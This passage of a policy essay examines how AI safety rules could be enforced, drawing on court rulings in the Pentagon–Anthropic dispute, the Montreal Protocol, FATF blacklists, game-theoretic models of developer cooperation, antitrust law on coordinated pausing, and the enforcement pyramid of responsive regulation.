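The courts disagreed about parts of the dispute. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her saying the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but not to impose such broad measures. She also noted that, days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make the company supply its technology.

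A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different legal rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but could not bar the whole federal government from using it. The dissenting judge thought that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

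Judge Lin's distinction is close to the one between non-coercive and coercive sanctions. The Pentagon is free to stop buying Claude, but when it forbids other companies to deal with Anthropic, it uses its authority over them to enlarge Anthropic's loss. Even if the Pentagon is right that elected governments should decide how to use weapons, it was putting pressure on a developer for keeping to a limit the developer had set itself.

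The dispute is also fairly good evidence that a company's own rule can be binding in effect, because Anthropic kept its restrictions even though doing so was expensive. It may have kept them because it had promised to, or because its staff and other customers would have objected if it had given in. It also argued that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, which would be a reason to refuse even without a rule. But the US government's buying power did not change Anthropic's position, so we shouldn't assume that a large customer could easily push a developer towards safety either.

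### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

Countries have used exclusion against each other with more success. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Hathaway and Shapiro count the protocol as an example of enforcement by exclusion.

The main risk was that factories would move to countries that hadn't joined. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it met the treaty's standards, so the limits encouraged countries to follow the rules and not just to sign.

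The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits changed countries' incentives. When few countries belong, a government loses little by staying out. Once most of its trading partners belong, staying out means losing their markets, so it does better by joining. The threat was also credible, because members that blocked imports were protecting their own manufacturers from competitors who still used cheap CFCs. A cloud company, by contrast, loses business when it turns away a frontier developer.

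Every member state of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed, because members rarely had to use them and other things also encouraged countries to join. Chemical companies found substitutes, and from the early 1990s richer members paid much of the cost of switching for poorer ones. China and India joined only after governments agreed to create a fund for this. The treaty is therefore good evidence that exclusion combined with help can work, but weaker evidence for exclusion alone.

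### How banks reacted to a list of countries

The Financial Action Task Force, a body of 39 members, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing but cannot force countries to follow them. Since February 2010 it has regularly published the names of countries that fall short. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that banks give this list its force.

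In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse described how she thinks the list works. International banks have to pay more attention to risky clients but struggle to judge which countries are risky, so they use the list. They check payments to and from listed countries more carefully, which makes the payments slower and more expensive, and they sometimes end their relationships with banks there. Local banks then press their government to change the law so that the task force will remove the country from the list.

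Morse tested this by measuring how quickly countries criminalized the financing of terrorism. According to her appendix to the article, the task force listed 57 countries between February 2010 and June 2016 and removed 46 of them in that period. Her largest comparison covers 137 countries. In any given period, a listed country that still lacked an adequate law was roughly six to ten times as likely to pass one as a similar unlisted country, depending on the statistical model. The effect was larger in countries with closer ties to international markets, as one would expect if banks were responsible.

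Listed countries might have changed faster just because they had more to fix, so Morse accounted for whether a country's ratings were bad enough to qualify for the list. Morse found that poor ratings alone made no detectable difference. But listing also brings monitoring by the task force and an agreed reform plan, and some countries may have responded to those. The task force also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership.

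Morse's evidence on the banks is more disputed. She found that international bank lending to countries fell after the task force listed them. As a check, she looked for a similar fall in 2006–2008, before the lists existed, and found none. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets explain the task force's influence. Morse's main estimate was a fall of about 14 percent, but because of missing data it covered only ten of the 47 listed countries. With all 47, the estimate shrinks to less than 3 percent and could be due to chance.

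A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), supports Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui studied the "grey list", the milder category to which most listed countries belong. They compared flows of money just before and after the task force published its decisions, and also over longer periods with controls for many economic conditions. When the task force listed a country, bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of its quarterly output. When the task force removed a country, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back. They suggest that banks find it harder to rebuild a relationship than to end one.

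Listing probably reduces some flows of money, though how much is uncertain. Governments may also have reacted to a loss they expected but never suffered, since officials and bankers widely believed that the list would hurt them. Exclusion would still have worked in that case, but its success would be fragile, because a government that stopped believing in the threat would have less reason to comply.

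Passing a law is also easier than stopping crime. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a former US Treasury official points out that Morse didn't test whether the standards reduced money laundering or terrorist financing, as Morse acknowledges. Banks that avoid a whole country also cut off people there who have done nothing wrong.

For AI, the most important detail is that the banks risked fines. The task force doesn't order them to withdraw from most listed countries, but national regulators fine banks that fail to screen their clients. Morse mentions a penalty of $1.1 billion against Standard Chartered for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Without that threat, a bank would have little reason to turn away a profitable client. If regulators published a list of developers that had broken safety rules, chip and cloud companies would likewise have little reason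 to refuse them, unless they could be fined for supplying a developer on the list.

### Could countries exclude each other over AI?

Members of an AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by selling advanced chips only to countries that followed the agreement's rules. For most countries this would be a serious threat. The companies that make chipmaking machines, memory and advanced chips are mostly in the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and a country that lost access to all of them would struggle to train a frontier model.

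China is the difficult case because it makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. So exclusion could still slow China down. But each year of exclusion also gives China a reason to build more chip factories, which weakens the threat of further exclusion.

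The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These controls are a refusal to trade with China, but they are coercive for the exporter. In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. A Chinese developer that finished every safety test would still face the controls, so they aren't a sanction for breaking a safety rule. Like the broad insurance exclusions, they give nobody a reason to be careful. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Those terms were also unrelated to safety testing.

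China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, but suspended them weeks later as part of a truce with the United States. Hathaway and Shapiro say exclusion is limited partly because it depends on the benefits of cooperation and favours the powerful. China and the United States are both powerful and each controls things the other needs, so each would hesitate to start excluding the other.

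In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. They could use it to agree on rules and on conditions for access to chips, but a dialogue doesn't by itself create any rules. *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting*, a commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, objects that exclusion is hard to apply outside formal treaties and institutions. The task force's list is a partial counterexample, because its standards aren't legally binding, although the task force has members, published criteria and a regular procedure for judging countries. If the United States and China created something similar, they could jointly put great pressure on everyone else but would have much less power to enforce it against each other.

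Some proposals therefore include force. In a 2023 *Time* essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, called for an international moratorium on large training runs and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. He wrote that people should fear a shooting war between countries less than a violation of the moratorium. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks.

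If a single breach could be catastrophic, exclusion is probably too slow, at least against a country that already has the chips. But a government with nuclear weapons may not believe a threat to bomb its data centres, because the bombing could start a war that would kill millions of people. The attackers would also have to find out what a data centre was being used to train.

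## Punishment of developers by one another

Frontier developers watch each other closely, and each loses business when another cuts corners. They also compete again with every new model. If one developer breaks a rule, its competitors may therefore punish it months later by abandoning the rule themselves or by ceasing to cooperate with it.

### How future releases can hold a developer to a rule

If two developers compete only once, each earns more in the invented payoff table by skipping the outside test, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that they release models repeatedly, and that each follows the rule until the other breaks it, then skips every later test. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

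In this illustration, a developer that keeps the rule earns 1,000 in every period. If it breaks the rule, it earns 1,400 once and 600 in each later period, so it gains 400 now and loses 400 every period afterwards. Let δ be the weight it places on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a million dollars next period is worth as much to it as $900,000 today. Keeping the rule pays if

1,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,400 + 600δ / (1 − δ).

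The left side is the value of earning 1,000 for ever, and the right side is the value of earning 1,400 once and 600 for ever after. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1,000 ≥ 1,400 − 800δ, so δ must be at least 400/800, or 0.5. For any payoffs of this kind, the condition is

δ ≥ temptation / (lone breaker's payoff − breakdown payoff).

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, keeping the rule is worth 10,000 and breaking it is worth 6,800. When δ is 0.4, keeping the rule is worth 1,667 and breaking it is worth about 1,800.

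In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five things that help AI companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Most of these affect the condition directly. For example, if a breakdown left each developer with 350 instead of 600, a weight of 400/1,050, or about 0.38, would be enough. The payoff to a developer that cooperates alone isn't in the condition, but it matters at the beginning, when neither developer knows whether the other will wait.

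When the condition holds, cooperation can last, but it may never start. If each developer expects the other to skip every test, each does best by skipping them too, however patient they are.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a breach takes two periods to detect, the developer collects the extra 400 twice before anyone responds, and the weight it must place on future payoffs for cooperation to hold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

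The grim trigger is also a poor way to enforce a safety rule. To punish an untested release, the other developer starts releasing untested models too, which puts outsiders in more danger. A single false accusation could also end cooperation for good. The developers could agree to resume testing after a while. In this example, a one-period punishment is too short, because a loss of 400 next period never outweighs a gain of 400 today. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.62.

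### If the race may soon end

Suppose both developers know that their tenth release will be the last. Neither can punish the other after that release, so both will break the rule on it. Since they will break it on the tenth release anyway, complying on the ninth gains them nothing, and they break it then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, so they break the rule from the first.

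Real developers don't know which release will be the last, but a high enough chance that the end is near can still lead them to break the rule. If a developer gives the next period a weight of 0.9 and thinks that each round has a 50 percent chance of being the last, its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below the 0.5 needed to keep the rule in the illustration, so the developer breaks it. With the same patience, it would keep the rule if it put the chance at 44 percent or less.

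The race could end with one developer so far ahead that the others can no longer hurt it. Some people expect this to result from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry. A developer that expects its next model to put it ahead for good has little reason to fear what its competitors might do the year after. This belief is enough to make it break the rule, even if the belief is wrong. A competitor that suspects it of believing this has a reason to break the rule first.

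In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought the case for the AI race having a definite endpoint was speculative, and suggested that companies might compete to stay ahead indefinitely. That would be better for cooperation than a race that ends, although they also cite research suggesting that endless technology races tend to entrench one company as the leader. A company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but it also has less to fear from other companies.

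The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more recent model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The more the winner stands to gain, the fewer situations there are in which any agreement is rational. In some situations, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins" describes the worst case for such agreements. If developers came to share his view, they would probably stop cooperating at about the time their models became most dangerous.

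### Who pays for the punishment

With more than two developers, skipping tests in revenge becomes even less sensible, because it also punishes the competitors that kept the rule. Developers could instead punish only the offender, for example by no longer telling it about security flaws they find or by refusing to sell it access to their models. But the punisher loses something too, so each developer would rather leave the punishing to the others.

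To extend the invented example, suppose one of six developers gains $400 million by breaking the rule. Each competitor that cuts off the offender costs it $110 million and loses $30 million itself. If four competitors do this, the offender loses $440 million, more than it gained, but if only three do, it loses $330 million. The offender has five competitors, so each can hope that the other four will act. If two of them hold back for this reason, the offender still profits from the breach.

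The two competitors keep the rule but don't help enforce it, which economists call second-order free-riding. A purely selfish developer would punish only if it expected to get something back, such as better behaviour in later rounds.

### Experiments on promises, fines and disapproval

People in experiments punish each other more than this reasoning suggests. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight a shared resource similar to a fishery. In each round, members divided their tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource. The shared resource paid less per token as people put more into it, but everyone was still tempted to put in too much.

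Members of some groups could talk to each other, once or repeatedly. In some groups, members could also pay a fee to fine another member. The table shows the results when each person had 25 tokens a round.

| What members could do | Share of the best possible yield | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
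| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Promises without penalties more than doubled the yield. Fines without an agreement left groups worse off than having no fines, once the money spent on them was counted. Groups that chose their own penalties did best and rarely had to use them, though they may have been more cooperative from the start. Ostrom and her co-authors tested only a few groups under some of these conditions, so the exact percentages matter less than the large differences.

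In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), David Masclet, Charles Noussair, Steven Tucker and Marie-Claire Villeval tested whether disapproval works without a financial penalty. In each of thirty rounds, members of four-person groups chose how much of their 20 tokens to contribute to a common pool. During the middle ten rounds, they could give each other up to ten points after seeing what everyone had contributed. In one version, each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings from that round, and the sender had to pay for it. In another, points expressed disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings.

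Both kinds of points increased contributions by a similar amount at first, but over time contributions became higher with monetary punishment than with disapproval alone. Criticism from other developers might likewise work well just after they agree on a rule, then lose some of its effect with repetition.

People will also choose to join a group that can penalize them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose in each of thirty rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and one whose members couldn't. In the first group, a member could pay one token to make another lose three. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end more than 90 percent did. They contributed almost everything they had to their group's pool, while contributions in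 the other group fell to zero.

This result is less encouraging for AI than it looks. Students who stayed out of the group with sanctions got nothing from its pool, but a developer that stays out of a safety agreement can take customers from the members while they wait for their tests, so members may want to leave.

Like the voters in Tyran and Feld's experiment, these students played for small sums and every breach was noticed, so the experiments can't show how large a sanction would stop a frontier developer. None of the students could become powerful enough to ignore a fine. But companies deal with each other for years, so they have more reason than the students did to care about future dealings. The experiments are more useful for comparing arrangements. They suggest that developers should agree on what counts as a breach before they start punishing each other, and that they shouldn't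 rely on disapproval alone.

### A public body that says what counts as a breach

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, explain how people can punish someone together without meeting to plan it. In their model, two buyers pay the same seller in advance for goods in every period. The seller can save money by delivering something worse than it promised. Either buyer can respond by refusing to buy in the next period, but only a boycott by both deters the seller.

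For example, suppose a seller charges each of two buyers 100, an honest delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer stays away for one period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 81 today, and cheating doesn't pay.

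Each buyer has a private view of what the seller owes, which others can't easily predict. One might consider a late delivery a serious breach while the other wouldn't care. Hadfield and Weingast therefore introduce a "common logic", a public system of reasoning that a third party, such as a merchants' guild or a council of village elders, uses to classify each delivery as wrongful or not. It has no power to punish anyone and only ensures that both buyers and the seller know which deliveries should lead to a boycott.

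A buyer has a selfish reason to join a boycott over a wrong done to the other buyer. If she keeps buying, the other buyer concludes that she no longer supports the common logic and stops boycotting too. The seller can then cheat them both. So she gives up one period's purchases to protect herself later. This is worthwhile only if she cares enough about the future and the common logic agrees with her own view often enough. The buyer who starts the first boycott needs an even closer match, because she has to boycott alone for a period to find out whether the other will join.

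Hadfield and Weingast argue that such a system needs several features we associate with law. It has to be stable, because otherwise people could infer little about future punishment from punishment today. It has to be open, so that people can bring their own complaints to it. And it must cover everyone whose help is necessary for punishment. They point out that it need not cover anyone else. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the model allows them to count only wrongs against the elite.

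Among frontier developers, an independent body would publicly decide whether a release had broken the testing rule, and each competitor would then decide separately whether to stop dealing with the offender. An auditor's report could start the process if it gave a clear verdict by a published standard. But the people most at risk from a dangerous model have no part in punishing developers, so the developers could settle on a rule that protects their own secrets and reputations and does little for the public. The body would therefore need outsiders to help write the standard.

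Developers also differ from the buyers in the model because they compete with the offender and profit when it loses business. This makes them more willing to punish, but also more willing to find a breach where there was none. In the model, every buyer's participation is essential, so no buyer can leave the punishing to others. In the illustration with six developers, the two that sat out would have been able to do so if the other three had been enough to deter the offender.

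### A model of voluntary promises in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises in a model of a race between two developers at a time. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. A winner that skipped the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies have earned more, rather than planning ahead.

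In the examples that Han and colleagues calculate, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If two developers both skip them and avoid disaster, each earns about 1.5 times as much per round as each of two careful developers would. If *p* is the probability of disaster, developers as a group do better by being careless when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means when *p* is below about 33 percent. When *p* is above about 78 percent, they learn to be careful without any rule. A rule is needed only between these two values, where developers would all earn more if all were careful but tend to become careless.

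A regulator that punished every unsafe developer would also slow down those in the low-risk range, and people may not know in advance which range a technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let developers promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only those who break it face punishment, which slows them down. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the punishment, but a developer that does so also slows itself down.

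The promises increased safety in the middle range more than punishment alone did, without suppressing fast development in the low-risk range. They work partly because a developer willing to promise will also skip precautions if the other refuses, so refusing doesn't secure a slow competitor. Some developers in the model still free-ride by keeping their promises but leaving the punishing to others. An outside institution removes this problem because no developer then has to slow itself down to punish.

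Han and colleagues have shown that a voluntary promise can be useful if breaking it brings a penalty. Their definition of a good outcome is much less convincing, because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. By that definition, both developers should skip precautions when the risk of disaster is 30 percent. That may be reasonable if "disaster" means that a product fails, but not if it means that people die. Including harm to outsiders would shrink the range of low risks at which skipping precautions counts as the better outcome, perhaps to almost nothing for the most dangerous models.

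The model also assumes that developers can see each other's breaches and slow each other down. But to slow a competitor, a developer would have to withhold something the competitor needs, and the developer may have no such thing.

### Proposals to pause or slow down together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead assesses how competition (antitrust) law would treat different versions of the scheme.

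| Version | What makes a developer pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract between each developer and the same auditor | Easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one developer's failed test still stops another's product |
| Formal agreement | A promise to the other developers | High |
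| Legal duty | A statute | Mostly disappears |

Under the scheme, a developer is supposed to stop because of another developer's test result. In the invented example, a developer whose own model passed could gain $400 million by continuing while its competitors paused. Public pressure might not be enough to stop it, since it could truthfully say that its own model had not failed any test. A developer close to a breakthrough would also be tempted to test less rigorously, while one that had fallen behind might welcome any result that stopped the leader. A jointly chosen auditor would help with both problems.

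In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but as Felstead notes, no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a conditional promise like those in Han and colleagues' model, but so far nobody has met the condition.

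The second of the three steps in Amodei's September 2026 essay is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that developers could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain success rate would need specified safety certificates before further development. Developers could also limit the compute they use, the kinds of training runs they do, or how far they let AI improve AI.

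The checkpoints would be easier to enforce than a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express compares such a limit with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground ones because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Competitors can't observe from outside how fast a developer's AI is improving itself, so they would depend on embedded evaluators.

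OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei's call on the day he published it, according to Holland & Knight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse it. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. An agreement without Meta would leave the others exposed to a competitor with plenty of money and compute. Amodei wrote that regulation would be the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

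Amodei also describes a way for developers to influence each other without any agreement. In his November essay, he wrote that he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors, but his account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. It is much less likely that a developer would give up $400 million, as in the invented example, to avoid losing a few recruits.

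### Competition law and the request for an exemption

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. A joint promise to train or release fewer models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

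Safety may be no defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead recounts a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He thinks that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but that a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state prosecutors can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

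Some lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and competition, and that the law already protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint work on safety methods, with later releases as a side effect. A court might see through the change of wording, but agreeing on a test really is different from agreeing on a release date.

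The law can also punish companies for agreeing to be less careful. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Frontier developers would run a similar risk if they secretly agreed to do no more than the minimum safety testing.

Developers also face a legal problem if they agree to punish an offender. A single company may generally refuse to deal with another, unless it does so to gain or protect a monopoly, but a joint refusal is much riskier. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of American dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild had its own tribunals to decide who had broken the rule, and the court didn't excuse the boycott on the grounds that copying was wrong. Modern courts are more tolerant of a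 group that expels a member, but less so if the group controls something its competitors need, as leading AI developers easily could.

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers avoid this problem because each reacts separately to a public verdict. Developers could try to do the same, but if executives discussed an offender at one of the regular meetings that the White House accord provides for and then all cut it off, a plaintiff could use the meeting as evidence of an agreement. The government's encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect them, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials can't approve a price-fixing scheme without authority from Congress.

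In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for government help with coordination, including a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

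Trump administration officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because both could shut out new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also saw no need for an exemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Anthropic, Google and his own company had been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver, but those talks were apparently not about slowing down.

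Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. In the payoff table, developers earn more when both wait, but the table doesn't show whether the extra money comes from safer products or from customers having fewer models to choose from. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller competitor, objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under a waiver. A waiver could answer his objection by requiring outsiders to decide when a pause begins and ends, and by letting any developer join on the same terms.

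Official guidance might help without a new law. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in 2026, but had not issued one by July. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance by October. It can also review a specific plan and say whether it intends to sue. A 2014 statement by both agencies reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, though Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

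Congress has considered a narrower measure, which Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The proposal, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A person familiar with the matter said it had become part of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the bill's final text was still unpublished in early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that if the proposal doesn't pass this year, its supporters will have to try again in January in a new Congress, with Democrats in control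 of both chambers.

As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal would let one developer warn the others that its model had escaped, but wouldn't let them agree to stop training similar models or to cut off a developer that kept training them.

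## State enforcement in the background

Competitors may need the government's permission to enforce a rule on each other, but they don't always need the threat of state enforcement. The Chinese pledges against footbinding held without any police. However, families no longer gained by breaking those pledges, whereas the developer in the invented example still gains $400 million by breaking the rule. Many people think customers, insurers and peers can hold a company to a rule only where the state could step in if they failed. This is much more plausible for rules that stay tempting to break, and other industries offer some evidence on it.

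### Why a regulator that can close a company may only have to talk

In the deterrence model that Gary Becker published in 1968, people break a rule when they gain more by it than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A regulator might conclude that it should fine every offender as heavily as it can. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting gently and getting tougher only with companies that refuse to comply. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) describes the steps of their "enforcement pyramid":

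1. An official explains what the rule is for and tries to persuade the company to follow it.
2. If the company doesn't, the regulator sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties.
3. If the company still refuses, it faces criminal penalties or loses its licence.

The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* adds that these first steps appeal to a company's sense of social responsibility. If the company gives in, the regulator becomes friendly again. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), argued that this mixture of toughness and forgiveness should suit both people who think companies only calculate their own interests and people who think they respond to norms. He added that regulators can take a gentle approach when they have severe sanctions available, as long as they have milder ones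 too.

The heaviest penalty can work without anyone using it. Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer has released its model without the outside test and refuses to withdraw it. A regulator can fine it $50 million and, if it still refuses, suspend its licence, which would cost it another $900 million (these figures are also invented). If the regulator could only impose the fine, the developer would pay it and keep $350 million of the $400 million. But if the developer sees a 50 percent chance that a suspension will follow, its expected loss is $500 million, so it does better to comply when an official first asks. The threat works here if the developer thinks the chance of a suspension is above about 39 percent.

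The middle steps help keep that chance high. A regulator whose only penalty was closing a company would be unlikely to use it over a late report, and companies would know that.

The pyramid was designed for companies that a regulator deals with for years, such as factories that keep polluting. It is less suitable for a release that could cause a disaster, because the harm might happen while the regulator was still issuing warnings. A developer could also ignore the persuasion and the warnings, earn most of its $400 million in the meantime, and comply just before the suspension. For such releases, the regulator would have to start much higher up the pyramid, for example by forbidding release until the test is finished.

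Harsher sanctions at the top of an enforcement pyramid also do not always make the milder ones below them work better. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. The article treats this as a refutation of the "big gun" idea as a general theory. Protest movements differ greatly from company regulation, so the finding has little bearing on fines or licences, but it is more relevant to the proposals to bomb data centres.

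### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

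*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The programme was a good test case because the association had almost no means of punishing members. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

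King and Lenox describe three ways such a programme could still work. Executives of dirty companies might be embarrassed in front of their peers, companies might adopt new values, or they might learn cheaper ways to cut waste. But a dirty company might also join because membership made it look clean, and then do less than if it had stayed out.

To find out, King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how poisonous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. To compare members with similar non-members, they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the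 industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

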